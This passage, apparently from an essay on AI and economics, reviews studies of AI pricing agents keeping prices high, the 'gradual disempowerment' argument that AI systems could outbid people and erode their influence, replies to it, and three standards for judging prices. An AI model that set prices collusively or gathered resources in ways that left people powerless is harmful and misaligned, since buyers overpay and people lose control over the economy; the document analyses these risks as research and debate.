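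Agents can charge high prices without acting as a cartel, in which sellers punish anyone who undercuts the rest. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. If the others were enforcing high prices, they would respond with cuts large enough to make the first cut unprofitable. Only one of nine language models with no special training for the pricing game did this. Others reached high prices through crude rules, and some changed their behaviour when the researchers merely multiplied all the prices by ten. Buyers pay too much either way, but measures to break up cartels won't lower prices that agents reached without one.

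Nearly all of this evidence is from simulations. Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose where two neighbouring competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. That software was older than the agents in these experiments, but the study suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulations.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these cases people still have money to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people now mainly because it depends on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. The money people spend on things like coffee comes mostly from doing useful work.

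If AI did the work, wages would no longer give people money to spend. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors, so people would also make fewer of the decisions. The change could begin before AI could do the work, because workers and employers would have less reason to invest in skills they expected machines to replace. Strikes would no longer be much of a threat, and boycotts would matter less as people controlled a smaller share of spending.

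Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people are richer than now but have less and less say in what the economy produces, and most activity eventually serves AI systems. Output grows quickly, so the change may not show up in official figures. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Some things, such as virtual entertainment, could still be cheap while food or housing became unaffordable.

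Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages doesn't make humanity as a whole poor. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, their pay may fall close to their running costs, as it does for Hanson's ems. For example, if AIs earn £100 billion and spend £98 billion of it renting compute, they keep £2 billion and the rest goes to the compute's owners. Governments could also tax the AIs' income and give it to people.

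Davidson concludes that a small group of people would become very powerful while most others lost influence. He thinks this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though AI systems did what people wanted.

Davidson's argument is a good answer to the claim that human spending must disappear when wages do. But people who live on capital have no other income if they lose it, and their share of capital could also shrink through dilution. Income from capital gives people less influence if the programs that invest and spend it don't follow their wishes. Davidson accepts that his objections are much weaker if AI is misaligned.

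In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only changes that reinforce one another and leave out political resistance and social conflict. People react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, so they may organise against it long before they lose their influence.

This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself expects serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Timing therefore matters, since people would be in a stronger position to resist while the economy still needed their work.

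### Three standards for a price

Whether prices still work after such changes depends on what people expect prices to do. The least demanding standard is that a price should clear the market, meaning that buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Some prices don't meet even that standard. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million, at which it was very unlikely to sell.

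A stricter standard is efficiency, which means that no change in what the economy makes, or in who gets it, could benefit one spender without harming another. The high prices in Lee's simulations clear the market but aren't efficient. About 2% of customers buy from none of the four sellers at the competitive price, compared with about 24% at the monopoly price. Some of these customers would pay 1.50 for a product that costs 1 to make. Ely and Szentes's final equilibrium also clears every market but is extremely inefficient, because the electricity in the example could provide 300 consumer goods and provides none.

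An efficient price can still fail a third standard, that it should reflect human welfare, because efficiency depends on who has money. Suppose one unit of electricity would heat a poor family's home for a night. The family can pay at most £2, and a data centre will pay £3. At a price of £2.50, the market clears and the data centre gets the electricity. This is efficient because the family can't offer the data centre enough to give it up. If the family had more money, it might pay £8 and would then get the electricity. The data centre's higher bid therefore doesn't show that its work matters more to anyone than the family's heating.

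The mines and robot factories could meet the first two standards forever without meeting the third. If their owners wanted only more robots, the prices of £100 and £50 would guide production exactly as they wished. More competition or better inspection wouldn't make the robots useful to people, because the markets would already be working properly. People would need money of their own, or a government able to take some of the steel for them.
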